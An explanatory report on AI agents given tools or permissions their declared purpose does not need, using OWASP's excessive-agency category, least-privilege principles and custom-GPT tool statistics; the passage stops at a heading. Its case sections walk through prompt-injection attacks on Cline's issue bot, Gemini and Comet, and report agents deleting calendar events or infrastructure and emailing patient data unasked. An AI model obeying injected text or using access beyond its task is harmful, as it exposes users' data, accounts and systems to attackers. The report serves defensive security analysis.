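# AI agents with tools their purpose does not need

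## What counts as an excess capability in an agent?

An AI agent is a language model that can call tools, over one or more steps, to carry out a request. A tool is an ordinary software function, such as one that searches a document store, sends an email or runs code. Since about 2023, companies have built agents for work such as answering staff questions, summarising documents and writing software. Many of these agents have tools with no plausible link to their job. For example, some agents that answer questions about company policy can also edit calendars, and some that summarise reports can also run code.

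Surplus tools matter because an agent acts through its tools. A model that misreads a request, or that an outsider has tricked, can delete a calendar entry only if it has a tool that deletes calendar entries. But counting surplus tools, or arguing for their removal, requires a way to tell them from useful ones. This is harder than the two examples suggest, because there are reasonable arguments for keeping both the calendar tool and the code tool.

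### How an agent gets its tools

A language model on its own only produces text. A developer turns it into an agent by writing a program that lets it use tools. Each tool has a name, a plain-language description and a schema that specifies its inputs. The program sends the list of tools to the model with the developer's instructions and the user's request. When the model's output names a tool and supplies inputs, the program runs the tool and returns the result to the model as text. This repeats until the model produces a final answer.

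Suppose a company gives its policy agent two tools, one that searches the staff handbook and one that creates, edits and deletes calendar events. An employee asks how much parental leave she can take. The program sends the model her question and both tool descriptions. The model calls the handbook search with the words "parental leave", the program runs the search and returns a few paragraphs, and the model writes an answer from them. If the model had called the calendar tool instead, the program would have run that call too, because no step in this process checks whether a tool fits the agent's job.

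That comparison should be made at the tool grant, which is the decision or default setting that makes a tool available to an agent. Sometimes nobody decides, because the platform the agent is built on turns the tool on by default. Tools can also be granted in bundles. An MCP server is a package that offers a set of tools to any agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common connection standard. A skill is a reusable bundle of instructions and code that an agent loads for a kind of task. A developer who wants one function from either may well get the others with it.

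"First-generation" is a working label, not an established term, for agents whose developer fixes the tool list at build time and keeps it the same for every task. The policy agent is one. Its model receives the calendar tool's description with every message, whether the user asks about parental leave or expenses or just says "good morning". Such an agent usually also has standing access, which lasts between tasks until someone removes it. Other designs select tools for each task. One advantage of a fixed list is that a reviewer can compare it with the agent's purpose once, before anyone uses the agent, and look for tools that do not belong.

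### Excessive agency

Security specialists call most of this problem "excessive agency". The term is an entry in the ranked list of risks for applications built on language models published by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines it as the vulnerability that lets a system take damaging actions in response to unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output, whatever made the output go wrong. The output may go wrong because of a badly written prompt, a weak model or prompt injection, which is text in a message, document or web page that makes an agent follow someone else's instructions. OWASP traces the vulnerability to three root causes: excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy.

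Excessive functionality means the agent has access to functions that the system's intended operation does not need. OWASP gives the example of a developer who wants an agent to read documents from a repository and picks a third-party tool that can also modify and delete them. Another example is a plugin that a team tried during development and stopped using but never disconnected.

Excessive permissions give a tool more access to the systems behind it than it needs. A tool that only reads from a database may log in with an account that can also insert, update and delete records, or a tool that fetches one user's files may use a privileged account that can open every user's files. Excessive autonomy means acting without adequate checks, as when an extension deletes a user's documents without asking for confirmation.

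OWASP's fullest example brings the three together. A personal assistant app has access to someone's mailbox so that it can summarise incoming email. The job requires a function that reads messages, but the plugin that the developer chose can send them as well. An attacker mails the user a message with hidden instructions, and the model, on processing it, directs the agent to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. The example is hypothetical, though real cases of the same shape exist. OWASP offers a separate fix for each cause:

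- The developer can use an extension that only reads mail.
- The app can connect to the mail service with read-only access, through OAuth, a standard way for a user to give an app limited rights over an account.
- The app can require the user to review every draft and press "send".

These fixes stop the theft at different points. A read-only extension gives the model no sending function to call. With read-only access, the model can still call the function, but the mail service refuses the request. Manual approval leaves both the function and the access in place and relies on the user to notice a strange draft. Approval is a sensible safeguard for an agent whose job includes writing email, but an odd one for a summariser, because the user has to vet messages that the app had no reason to write. OWASP also mentions limiting how fast the app can send mail, but only as a way to reduce the damage.

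An excess capability is a tool or function that an agent has been granted but does not need for its declared purpose, which is what its owner says it is for in its description, instructions or approval record. An excess permission is wider access than the purpose requires, through a tool that the purpose does need. Autonomy is a separate question, since an agent can have too little supervision while using a tool it needs.

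Excessive agency has moved up OWASP's list. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity and a supporter of the project, describes it as "now number three" in a September 2026 press release (OWASP, 2026). It was previously sixth, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). The 2026 edition is the first in which incidents affected the order. OWASP collected records of 7,714 incidents, found 6,639 detailed enough to classify, and gave them a quarter of the weight in the ranking, with a vote of practitioners making up the rest (ReversingLabs, 2026). Bargury says the vote and the incidents agree most clearly on excessive agency.

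The ranking is decent evidence that practitioners worry about the category and that something is going wrong in it, but it is poor evidence about unneeded tools in particular, because the category also includes accounts with too many permissions and missing approvals. Since December 2025, OWASP has also kept a companion list for agentic applications. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that the older list treats the model as a component of an application, while the companion list treats it as an actor, and that the two lists cross-reference each other on excessive agency.

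Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, disputes the high ranking. He told ReversingLabs that a system can repair itself only if the AI has enough agency to do so, and that limiting this agency for safety leaves an organisation with something less capable and less secure. His argument is reasonable for agents meant to find and fix faults, but those agents need repair tools for their purpose, so the tools are not excess. The argument doesn't justify giving a mail summariser a send function.

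### Least functionality and least privilege

Both parts of this problem are older than language models, and security engineers have a rule for each. Under least functionality, a system should contain only the functions its purpose needs, and under least privilege, each part of a system should have only the access its work needs.

NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, includes both in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. Least functionality is control CM-7. It requires an organisation to configure a system to provide only "mission essential capabilities" and to prohibit or restrict the functions, ports, protocols, software and services that it has listed as unwanted, according to the copy of the control in myctrl.tools' *CM-7 Least Functionality*. NIST's guidance adds that some functions that systems routinely provide by default may not be necessary. It also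 advises organisations to limit each component to a single function where feasible and to consider removing unused software, according to the Open Security Architecture copy, which includes more of the guidance.

Least privilege is an older idea. In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. NIST's catalogue lists least privilege as AC-6, under access controls, and lists CM-7 under configuration controls.

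The calendar tool shows why the separation is useful. Suppose the company restricts the tool as tightly as it can, so that it reaches only one shared calendar, named "Training", and acts under the account of the employee who is asking. The agent can then change nothing that she could not change herself. A reviewer who compares this access with what a calendar editor needs will find nothing to cut. But the agent's job is to answer questions, which never requires moving a training day, so the editing function violates least functionality even though its access is narrow.

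A necessary tool can also have more access than it needs. If the handbook search logs in with an account that can open payroll files, it violates least privilege but not least functionality, because the agent needs the search.

Read strictly, Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege already covers both cases, provided the reviewer measures privileges against the agent's job. An agent whose job is answering questions needs no right to edit calendars, however narrow. But reviewers can easily measure privileges against the tool's job instead, and then a calendar editor with access to one calendar looks exemplary. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, Google's guidance for app builders, puts everything under least privilege but has developers take two separate steps. They first limit the "toolbox" to the tools that the model absolutely needs, and then restrict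 the permissions behind those tools.

NIST wrote its controls for computer systems in general and is still working out how they apply to AI. NIST describes its project on the subject, now called Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems, as a series of overlays for securing such systems with the SP 800-53 controls. NIST's proposed use cases include single-agent and multi-agent systems.

### The plausible-link test

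One question is enough to sort most tools. Can someone name a request, within the declared purpose, that needs this function?

The question applies to each function rather than to the whole tool, because one tool often contains several functions, as the mail plugin does. Answering it requires an actual request, in words a user might type, since "it could be useful for scheduling" is too vague to check. A workable reading of "needs" is that without the function the agent could not carry out the request, or would often get it wrong, and that nothing narrower would be enough. Requiring the request to be strictly impossible without the function would rule out nearly every tool, while accepting any function that might help would rule out almost none.

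The plausible-link test is lenient, because a single good request within the agent's purpose is enough to justify a function for all of the agent's work. Some researchers are stricter and judge over-privilege task by task, so that a mail tool is excess during any task that involves no mail.

The best argument for the calendar tool is that staff may ask when the next training day is, and the calendar is more likely to have the correct date than a handbook last revised in January. The function that reads the training calendar is therefore not an excess capability, provided that the agent's purpose extends to training. The functions that create, edit and delete events are excess, because the agent can answer questions without changing the calendar. An employee who learns the date may also want it in her diary, but she is then asking the agent to book something, and an owner who wants the agent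 to take bookings can say so in its description.

Code execution in a summariser is a less clear case. A manager might upload a long report on 312 branches and ask for a summary that includes how many lost money. A model that works through the table as text may miscount, whereas a few lines of code can count the rows exactly. The argument for including the tool is strong because a wrong total makes for a bad summary, so exact counting is part of the agent's purpose.

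This argument justifies only calculations on the table in the document. A code interpreter can usually do far more, because it is a general-purpose tool with an open-ended range of actions, like a shell (which runs operating-system commands) or a web browser. Depending on how the developer has set it up, code in the interpreter may open other files, install software or connect to outside servers, none of which is needed for a summary. The reviewer can't check every possible action, so they have to apply the test to what the surrounding environment permits.

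OWASP recommends avoiding open-ended extensions where possible. In its example, an app needs to write output to a file. A developer could give it a shell, which would also let it run any other command, or build an extension that only writes files. The equivalent for the summariser is a tool that counts, adds and filters the rows of a table. Such a tool can't do every calculation, so the developer may prefer to keep the interpreter but confine it to the uploaded document, with no network connection. An interpreter with open access to files and the network has excess capability, but one confined this way has little or none.

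### How the wording of the purpose changes the answer

All these verdicts depend on the declared purpose, which owners can word more or less as they like. The table below shows the test's results for four functions under three descriptions that could all fit the same staff agent.

| Function | "Help staff" | "Answer staff questions about leave and training" | "Answer questions from the leave policy" |
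|---|---|---|---|
| Search the leave policy | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Read the training calendar | Passes | Passes: "When is the next training day?" | Fails: the answer does not come from the policy |
| Edit calendar events | Passes: "Move my review to Friday" | Fails | Fails |
| Run any code | Passes: "Turn this spreadsheet into a chart" | Fails: a calculator can work out part-year leave | Fails, for the same reason |

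Someone inventive could use the purpose "help staff" to justify any tool, because almost anything a computer does might help some member of staff, whereas "answer questions from the leave policy" justifies very little beyond search. The last row shows that a purpose that looks purely verbal can still involve arithmetic. An employee who joined in March may ask how many days of leave she has this year, and the agent has to apply a formula in the policy to her start date. That is a good reason to add a calculator, but not a general-purpose code tool.

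Whether the send function in OWASP's mail example is excessive also depends on wording. OWASP calls the app a "personal assistant", which might reasonably send email. The function counts as excessive only because OWASP also says that the app needs mailbox access to summarise incoming messages. If the developer had written "help the user with email", the same function would not have counted as excessive, though an attacker could have exploited it in the same way.

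NIST's control CM-7 leaves a blank for each organisation to define its own "mission essential capabilities", so an organisation that defines them broadly can satisfy the control with a sprawling system. A vague purpose therefore hides excess capabilities without removing them. An owner can also look at the tools an agent already has and write a purpose broad enough to cover them. It is sounder to write down the purpose first, as the requests the agent should handle, and only then look at the list of tools.

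A purpose that is worded too narrowly can also mislead. If staff regularly and usefully ask the leave-policy agent about training days, the calendar reader counts as excess under the written purpose even though it does work the owner wants done. The owner should correct the description and can keep the tool. But the owner should not widen the purpose to "help staff" just to cover one calendar lookup, because every other tool on the list would then qualify too.

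## What do documented mismatches look like?

Published cases fall into three patterns, based on what the owner would have to remove. Some agents have a tool unrelated to their job, which the owner could remove entirely without affecting the job. Others have a related tool with functions the job doesn't need, like the mail summariser's plugin, or with permissions it doesn't need, like the handbook search that can open payroll files.

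Seven cases are documented well enough to sort. Three are incidents that affected real companies or patients, and four are demonstrations by security researchers on commercial products. Most of these researchers work for firms that sell security products or, in one case, a rival browser, so they have a reason to pick striking examples. But Google, Perplexity and ServiceNow changed their products after hearing from them.

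### A tool unrelated to the purpose

The clearest case with real damage involved a bot that sorted bug reports. The developers of Cline, an AI coding tool, keep its code on GitHub, where anyone with an account can open an "issue" to report a fault. Each new issue triggered a workflow that ran Claude, Anthropic's language model, to analyse it and respond. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the flaw, as saying the workflow was meant to automate the first response.

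Khan's *Clinejection* reports that the workflow gave the model eight tools: a shell, functions to read, write and edit files, two kinds of file search, and functions to fetch web pages and search the web. The tools for reading and searching the code pass the plausible-link test, because a useful first reply may say where the fault probably lies. The tools for writing and editing files fail it, because a first reply changes no code. The shell is harder to judge, because the bot has to post its reply and could do so by running a command, but a function that only posts comments would be enough.

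Anyone with a GitHub account could trigger the bot by opening an issue. As Willison (2026) explains in his blog entry *6th March 2026*, the workflow passed the issue's title to the model, so a stranger could write a title that made the model run any command. Khan showed that an attacker could then steal the credentials Cline used to publish its software. He disclosed the flaw publicly on 9 February 2026. Eight days later, an unknown person exploited it to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program, according to Snyk's *How "Clinejection" Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026). For about eight hours, updating the program also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on the developer's machine.

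Cline deprecated the release and revoked the publishing token that day, and it reported no evidence that user data had leaked, according to the AI Incident Database, a public register of AI failures. Cline described OpenClaw itself as non-malicious. It has also removed the issue-sorting workflow, which it could have done earlier. Khan had privately reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January, according to *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*.

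The bot's tools were only part of the cause. Snyk also lists weaknesses in how GitHub stored files between automated jobs and how Cline handled credentials. But the attack began when a model ran commands for a stranger, and sorting bug reports doesn't require the ability to run arbitrary commands.

Google's Gemini assistant is a different kind of example because the tool that caused the problem was unrelated to the user's request but was a normal part of the product. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) tested Gemini's web and mobile apps and the Gemini-powered Google Assistant. Google designed these assistants to answer questions, draft emails, schedule meetings and control the user's phone. Through Google Home, the mobile app can also operate lights, locks and other household devices.

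Researchers, using only their own accounts, sent a calendar invitation with instructions hidden in the title. The user then asked Gemini about upcoming events. When the user later thanked it for the answer, Gemini opened the windows in the flat, switched on the boiler or turned on the lights, depending on the invitation.

Google had built in some protection against this. Gemini divides its work among specialised agents, including one for the calendar and one for the home. A central model plans the work, and only it can start another agent. Each agent keeps its working text private, but the calendar agent has to return an answer to the central model. Here the answer included the title of the invitation, which contained the attacker's text. The text therefore reached the central model, which could start the home agent.

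Answering a question about next week's meetings doesn't require opening a window, so the home tools are unrelated to the request. They are still part of the assistant's purpose, since people do ask it to turn on the boiler. The same study also contains an example of an extra function, in which the user asked Gemini to read out the week's events and the calendar agent deleted one of them. The request needed only the calendar agent's reading function.

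Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical risk. Their scoring combines how bad the outcome would be with how easy the attack is to mount, but doesn't measure how often attempts succeed. The study is therefore good evidence that such attacks work and take little skill, but not of how likely a user is to face one.

The team reported its findings to Google in February 2025. Google responded with more confirmation requests before sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, and classifiers that try to detect injected instructions. In its statement, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the team had sent it videos of the demonstrations. The team estimated that mitigations could reduce the risk to between very low and medium. None of the measures in Google's statement removes the agent's access to home tools during a conversation about the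 calendar.

### A related tool with extra functions

Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, has a built-in assistant that can read pages and act on them. Chaikin and Sahib describe a test in *Agentic Browser Security* in which a user clicked a button to summarise a Reddit discussion. One comment contained hidden instructions, which the assistant followed without further input from the user. It read a one-time login code in the user's email and posted it in the discussion, where an attacker could use it to take over the user's Perplexity account.

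To summarise a page, an assistant only needs a function that reads the page. Comet's assistant could also visit other sites, open messages and post comments. It had excess permission too, because it worked inside every account the user was logged in to. An assistant that books flights does need to click, type and use accounts, but Comet's assistant had the same powers when the user asked only for a summary.

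Chaikin and Sahib make this point themselves, asking whether a browser needs to open someone's email to summarize a Reddit thread. They propose that the browser act on the web only in a separate mode that users can't enter by accident. Their question is fair, though they have a commercial interest in the comparison because they work for Brave, which makes a competing browser and is developing an assistant with similar powers.

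Perplexity released a first fix two days after Brave's report of 25 July 2025, but Brave found it incomplete the next day. A test on 13 August suggested that the fix now worked. Brave published its findings a week later, then tested again and concluded that Perplexity still hadn't fully dealt with this kind of attack. Brave's security team later found weaknesses in other AI browsers too. In a follow-up that Willison quotes in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, the team called the problem "a systemic challenge" for the whole category.

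An AI transcription tool disclosed patient information from an Ontario hospital, although no attacker was involved. In September 2024, a physician who no longer worked there installed Otter.ai, which records and summarizes meetings, on a personal device and gave it access to his digital calendar. The calendar still contained invitations to the hospital's hepatology rounds, where doctors discuss patients with liver disease. He no longer attended, but the tool joined the online meeting on 23 September. It then emailed a summary, with a link to the full transcript, to all 65 people on the invitation, according to Scassa's *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach*. The summary and transcript contained sensitive health information about seven patients.

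A note-taker can use the calendar to find the next meeting, but emailing the notes to everyone invited is harder to justify. That function is surplus if the job is to take notes for one person, though it has a plausible link to a job that includes sharing minutes, since a user might well say "send the minutes to the group". In either case, the tool sent the email without being asked, which OWASP calls excessive autonomy. The harm was real, but the case is therefore weaker evidence of a surplus function than Comet is.

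The official investigation instead blamed "two critical security gaps", according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI bot sends confidential info to Ontario hospital patients*. The physician had used a personal email address in the meeting group, against hospital policy, and the organiser had not removed him from the invitation when he left in June 2023. The hospital reported the breach to Ontario's Information and Privacy Commissioner in December 2024, according to the commissioner's October 2025 letter, which is reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

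The hospital's first response included cancelling the physician's invitation, which keeps this former colleague's note-taker out of that series of meetings but doesn't block other attendees' note-takers. Carters' *Provincial Regulator Weighs in on AI Transcription Tools After Hospital Privacy Breach* (2026) presents the case as a warning about unapproved AI tools. The hospital had never written down a purpose for this tool or granted it any access. The physician gave it access when he connected his own calendar, and through the invitation that access extended to a meeting he no longer had any right to attend.

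### A related tool with excess permission

ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use to run IT support and other internal services. One of its products came with example AI agents, including the Record management AI agent, which had a tool called "Create the record". Managing records includes creating them, but according to the security company AppOmni, the tool could create records in any table, including those that hold user accounts and administrator rights. Managing support tickets, for example, does not require creating an administrator.

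AppOmni's researcher, Aaron Costello, also found a serious login flaw in the same family of products. An outsider who knew a user's email address could pose as that user in a conversation with ServiceNow's chatbot system. By combining the flaw with the example agent, Costello created a new account with full administrator rights. The agent asked for confirmation before each change, but the person posing as the user could give it.

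The login flaw was clearly the root of the problem, and an agent acting for a genuine administrator could arguably have the right to create accounts. Still, AppOmni's analysis gives an unusually direct estimate of how much risk the agent added. AppOmni judged that the login flaw posed a relatively small risk on its own. At most, an attacker could send human support staff a message that appeared to come from a trusted colleague, and could not see any reply. With the agent, the same flaw let an attacker take control of the whole system. The agent was also identical for every customer who had installed the product, so an attacker did not have to find out what each organisation had built.

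AppOmni reported its findings on 23 October 2025. Within a week, ServiceNow had replaced the credentials involved and removed the agent. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the public record of the flaw, followed on 12 January. ServiceNow has since documented an agent of the same name. Its *Record management AI agent* (2026), updated in August, again lists a "Create the record" tool. The page names the roles that govern access to the agent and its data, and says that third-party agents can't use it by default. It doesn't say which tables the tool can write to, which is what a reviewer would most want to know.

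Microsoft's Copilot Studio lets staff build AI agents without writing code. The security company Tenable used it to build a travel agent for an invented business and filled the booking file with fake names and card numbers. The agent books trips, sends summaries and lets customers change their reservations. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) reports two failures despite the agent's restrictive instructions.

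Tenable got a travel-booking agent to cut the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0. The agent needed an editing function so customers could change travel dates and the number of guests, but the function could edit every field in a reservation, including the price. Tenable had also chosen an action that fetches one reservation at a time, expecting this to keep customers from seeing each other's bookings. When a user asked for several reservation numbers, the agent ran the action several times and returned other customers' card details. The action should have limited whose records the agent could fetch, rather than how many it could fetch in one call.

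This demonstration shows that someone can easily build such an agent in Copilot Studio, but not that any travel company has done so. Tenable both owned and attacked the agent, so there is no repair to report. It recommends restricting write access to particular fields, even if that means splitting a data store in two. The travel agent could then read prices but not change them.

The largest case involved Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft, although the AI did less in this case than in the others. Many customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records. The connection relied on OAuth tokens, which are stored keys that work without a password. Between 8 and 18 August 2025, attackers used stolen tokens to export large amounts of data from Drift customers' Salesforce systems (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Widespread Data Theft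 Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*). The attackers then searched the data for passwords and access keys to other systems. Google, which investigated the theft, told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected.

The attackers got into Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June, and from there they reached the Drift systems that stored the tokens, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*. They did not trick a language model. Salesloft said the campaign did not result from a weakness in Drift, SecurityWeek reports. That may be true of how the attackers got the tokens, but the access each token gave them determined how much they could take.

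A sales chat agent has good reasons to use customer records, for instance to look up a visitor's company or save a new enquiry. It is much harder to think of a conversation that needs thousands of support cases, and the attackers requested up to 10,000 in one query. Larsen and colleagues describe what the attackers took, but not what access each customer had approved or why Drift needed it. It is therefore reasonable to infer from the queries that Drift had excess permission, but this is less certain than the verdict on ServiceNow's agent.

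The tokens also worked whether or not anyone was using the chat. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace. Google found that the attackers had also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. It revoked those tokens and disabled Drift's connection to Workspace. The connection between Salesforce and Salesloft was working again on 7 September.

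### Do most incidents involve related tools?

The answer depends partly on whether one judges a tool against the whole product or against the request that the user made.

| Case | Against the product's whole purpose | Against the request at hand | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cline's issue bot | Unrelated tools: file editing and, arguably, the shell | The same | Incident |
| Gemini | No clear mismatch | Unrelated tool (home devices) and extra function (deleting events) | Demonstration |
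| Comet | No clear mismatch | Extra functions and excess permission | Demonstration |
| Otter.ai | Extra function, arguably: emailing everyone invited | No request: the tool acted by itself | Incident |
| ServiceNow's example agent | Excess permission | No genuine request: an impostor gave the orders | Demonstration |
| Copilot Studio travel agent | Excess permission | Excess permission | Demonstration with invented data |
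| Drift | Excess permission, probably | No request: thieves used the tokens directly | Incident |

Five of the seven cases show a mismatch when the tools are compared with the product's whole purpose. In four of those five, the product had some reason to have the tool or connection involved. Only Cline's bot had tools with no good link to its job. Each pattern includes one of the three real incidents, but three is far too few to establish a trend.

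A longer list of accidents, in the security consultancy Bishop Fox's article *Otto Support*, gives some support to the idea that related tools predominate. None of the accidents involves a tool unrelated to the agent's job. In one, a coding agent with permission to manage an organisation's cloud infrastructure deleted the infrastructure and two and a half years of data. In another, an agent connected to its owner's inbox began planning to delete her older emails in bulk. Managing infrastructure requires tools that change it, and an email agent needs access to email. *Otto Support* introduces its examples as cases of agents with "more tools than the task requires", which doesn't quite fit, because these agents had too much permission or too little supervision. Bishop Fox is summarising other people's reports, so its list deserves less weight than the seven cases.

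Unrelated tools are much easier to find in invented examples. *I Scanned 5 Common LangChain Agent Patterns. Every Single One Was Over-Permissioned* reports a test of Rezgui's own scanner on five short agents written with LangChain, a library for building agents. One monitors software builds and reports failures, yet it has a shell and a tool that runs Python code. Another researches topics on the web and can send email. The article says such patterns appear in tutorials and production code, but the five agents are teaching samples, and it names no deployment that uses them. Bishop Fox likewise built the server in its article as a deliberately vulnerable training exercise. Such examples explain the problem well, but they don't show how often it occurs.

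The documented cases may understate how common and harmful unrelated tools are. Security researchers tend to test products with many users, such as Gemini and Comet, whose broad purposes cover almost any tool. Many agents with narrow jobs, like the staff-policy agent, run inside a single company, where outside researchers can seldom test them. Also, nobody files an incident report about an unneeded tool until somebody misuses it. Cline's bot was an exception on both counts, because its job was narrow but its configuration was open to outsiders, and Khan found the flaw before the attacker used it. Finding out how many other agents have such tools requires examining their tool lists, even when nothing has gone wrong.

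## How common are unneeded tools, and how do they get there?

No published count seems to exist of AI agents with tools their purpose doesn't need. The closest substitute is the public record of custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that people set up for a particular job. OpenAI announced them in November 2023, and any paying user could build one without programming, by writing instructions, uploading reference files and ticking boxes for tools. The tools stayed the same for every conversation until the builder changed them, so custom GPTs are first-generation agents. Each public GPT had a page that listed its tools, and many had a category such as "Writing" or "Programming", so researchers could compare the tools of hundreds of thousands of simple agents with a rough label of their purpose.

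### The tools in custom GPTs

Zhao, Ikram and Kaafar (2024), in *GPTs Window Shopping*, analysed 334,348 GPTs, the newest from 20 January 2024. Of these, 93.58% could browse the web, 87.09% could generate images and 49.45% could run Python code. Only 2.96% had "Actions", which connect a GPT to an outside service and take some technical work to set up. Another 3.21% had none of these tools. The table gives the shares for each named category, calculated from the paper's counts.

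| Category | GPTs | Browsing | Image generation | Code execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 8,288 | 93.8% | 73.5% | 69.3% |
| Research | 12,159 | 93.7% | 80.4% | 48.9% |
| Productivity | 18,588 | 92.2% | 83.3% | 41.8% |
| Education | 19,572 | 93.4% | 85.1% | 39.4% |
| Writing | 9,813 | 91.4% | 84.0% | 33.1% |
| DALL-E (images) | 4,639 | 83.4% | 98.0% | 30.6% |
| Lifestyle | 20,474 | 92.3% | 87.4% | 29.7% |

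More programming GPTs could draw pictures (6,092) than could run code (5,744). Whether the image tool was surplus depends on the GPT. A user of a GPT that helps build phone apps might say "draw an icon for my app", which is enough to pass the plausible-link test. Such a request is hard to imagine for a GPT that explains error messages. The 73.5% is therefore an upper limit on the share of programming GPTs with a surplus image tool. The true share is probably still high, since most programming help involves no pictures, but finding it would require reading each description.

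A third of the writing GPTs, 3,252 of 9,813, could run code. Running code can help with writing. If a student wants an essay cut to exactly 500 words, a line of code counts the words more reliably than the model does. Some builders may also have switched the tool on just to upload reference material. According to *Creating and editing GPTs*, OpenAI's current instructions for builders, a GPT accepts some file types only when the code setting is on. If the same rule applied in early 2024, some writing GPTs needed the setting to accept their files.

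The categories are only a rough guide to purpose, because about 72% of the GPTs had no category or were in "Other", and 95 GPTs in the image generation category couldn't generate images. The counts also include every tool that builders enabled, whether or not users needed it or the model ever used it. Only 28.5% of the GPTs had more than ten conversations, so many of these tools probably never ran. The data show fairly clearly that builders seldom trimmed the tool list to fit the GPT's purpose, but not how many individual tools were surplus.

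### Did the default settings cause this?

The builder had a separate tick-box for each of the three common tools, as Willison described when custom GPTs launched. Wu, Jaff and colleagues (2025), in *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems*, report that OpenAI ticked browsing and image generation by default, and suggest that this "could be" why the two were so common. Someone who ignored the tool settings would therefore have published a GPT with both.

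The differences between categories support this explanation. Code execution was on in 29.7% of lifestyle GPTs and 69.3% of programming GPTs, so people seem to have added it more often when they had a use for it. Image generation varied much less. Excluding GPTs made for images, it ranged from 73.5% of programming GPTs to 87.4% of lifestyle GPTs. The lower share among programming GPTs shows that some builders turned it off because it didn't suit the job, but most left it on.

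The default, which pre-ticked the boxes for browsing and images, is probably the main reason so many programming GPTs could generate images. It explains less about browsing, which many builders would have chosen anyway because it helps with so many kinds of question. No one has tested this by giving some builders a form with every box unticked. The default also doesn't explain why 62.2% of the GPTs with no category could run code, far more than in most named categories. One guess is that many of these GPTs were general assistants or experiments.

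A later sample had similar results. In May 2024, Wu and colleagues collected 119,543 GPTs, mostly from unofficial directories. Browsing was turned on in 92.3% of them, image generation in 85.5% and code execution in 53.0%, and 4.6% had Actions.

Browsing, image generation and code execution appear to be less common among the most popular GPTs. *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (Wu, Wu and Zheng, 2025) examined 96 GPTs at the top of OpenAI's store rankings and identified browsing in 65, image generation in 48 and code execution in 40. About a third had tools that the builder had defined, compared with a few per cent of GPTs in general. Builders of successful GPTs may choose their tools more carefully. But the sample was small and unusual, and the researchers inferred the tools from each GPT's instructions, so they may have missed some that the instructions don't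 mention. The lower figures don't show that unneeded tools became rarer between 2024 and 2025.

OpenAI's current instructions list web search, image generation, code execution, an editor for longer documents called Canvas, and "apps", which are services the user has connected to ChatGPT. They don't specify which of these are on by default. Apps add a complication that the 2024 counts didn't have, because a GPT whose builder enables them without restrictions can use the tools available to whoever is chatting with it. A recipe GPT could then have access to one person's email and another's task list without the builder knowing. ChatGPT may ask the user to confirm before it uses an app.

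OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* gives 11 December 2026 as the standard retirement date for custom GPTs, and people with personal accounts can no longer create them. OpenAI wants builders to move to plugins, which combine instructions, reference files and connected apps. It has also introduced "workspace agents" for teams, which 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updates ChatGPT with Codex-powered ‘workspace agents’ for teams* (2026) describes as the replacement for custom GPTs. The GPT counts are therefore mostly of historical interest as a measure of OpenAI's products, but they remain the best large-scale evidence of what people do when a platform chooses tools for them.

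### The supply of tools for other agents

No comparable record exists for the agents that companies build for themselves, because their tool lists are private, but researchers can count publicly available tools. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) monitored public collections of MCP servers, and its paper *How are AI Agents used?* covers 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026.

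AISI separated tools that only read or analyse information from "action" tools, which change something outside the agent, for instance by running code or operating a computer. Action tools rose from 24% to 65% of monthly downloads in 16 months. General-purpose tools, such as web browsers, grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 95% of those general-purpose downloads were action tools.

These figures measure how many tools are offered and downloaded, but not how many are unneeded, because a download record doesn't include the purpose of the agent that will use the tool. Many of the downloads were probably justified, since software development and other IT work accounted for 90% of them and coding agents have good reason to run code. Still, the shift suggests that unneeded tools are becoming more capable. If packages that bundle several tools resemble the market as a whole, a developer who installs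 one for a single function is now more likely to also get tools that can take actions.

The supply of tools is also growing because AI has made them easier to write. AISI detected AI assistance in 6% of new servers in January 2025 and 55% a year later. Over the same year, the number of servers that can make payments rose from 46 to more than 1,200. Few kinds of agent have a declared purpose that includes spending money, so a carelessly granted payment tool would be easy to recognise. AISI didn't examine which agents had received these tools.

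In *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) used a program to search the source code of 2,562 servers from MCP Market, an online directory, for sensitive operations. They found network operations in 1,438 servers (56%), operations that control the computer, such as starting another program, in 1,237 (48%), and risky file operations in 613.

This isn't a count of surplus functions either, since a weather tool has to contact a weather service. But the study does show that a tool's description may not cover everything its package can do. MCP servers often run on the user's own machine with the user's own rights. Li and colleagues describe a plugin for publishing blog posts that can start other programs and copy files without restriction. Publishing may well require starting a program, for instance to upload the finished page, but it is much harder to see why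 the plugin should be able to copy any file on the computer. A reviewer who saw only a tool called something like "publish post" would have no reason to suspect that it could.

### Tools that come with a platform or package

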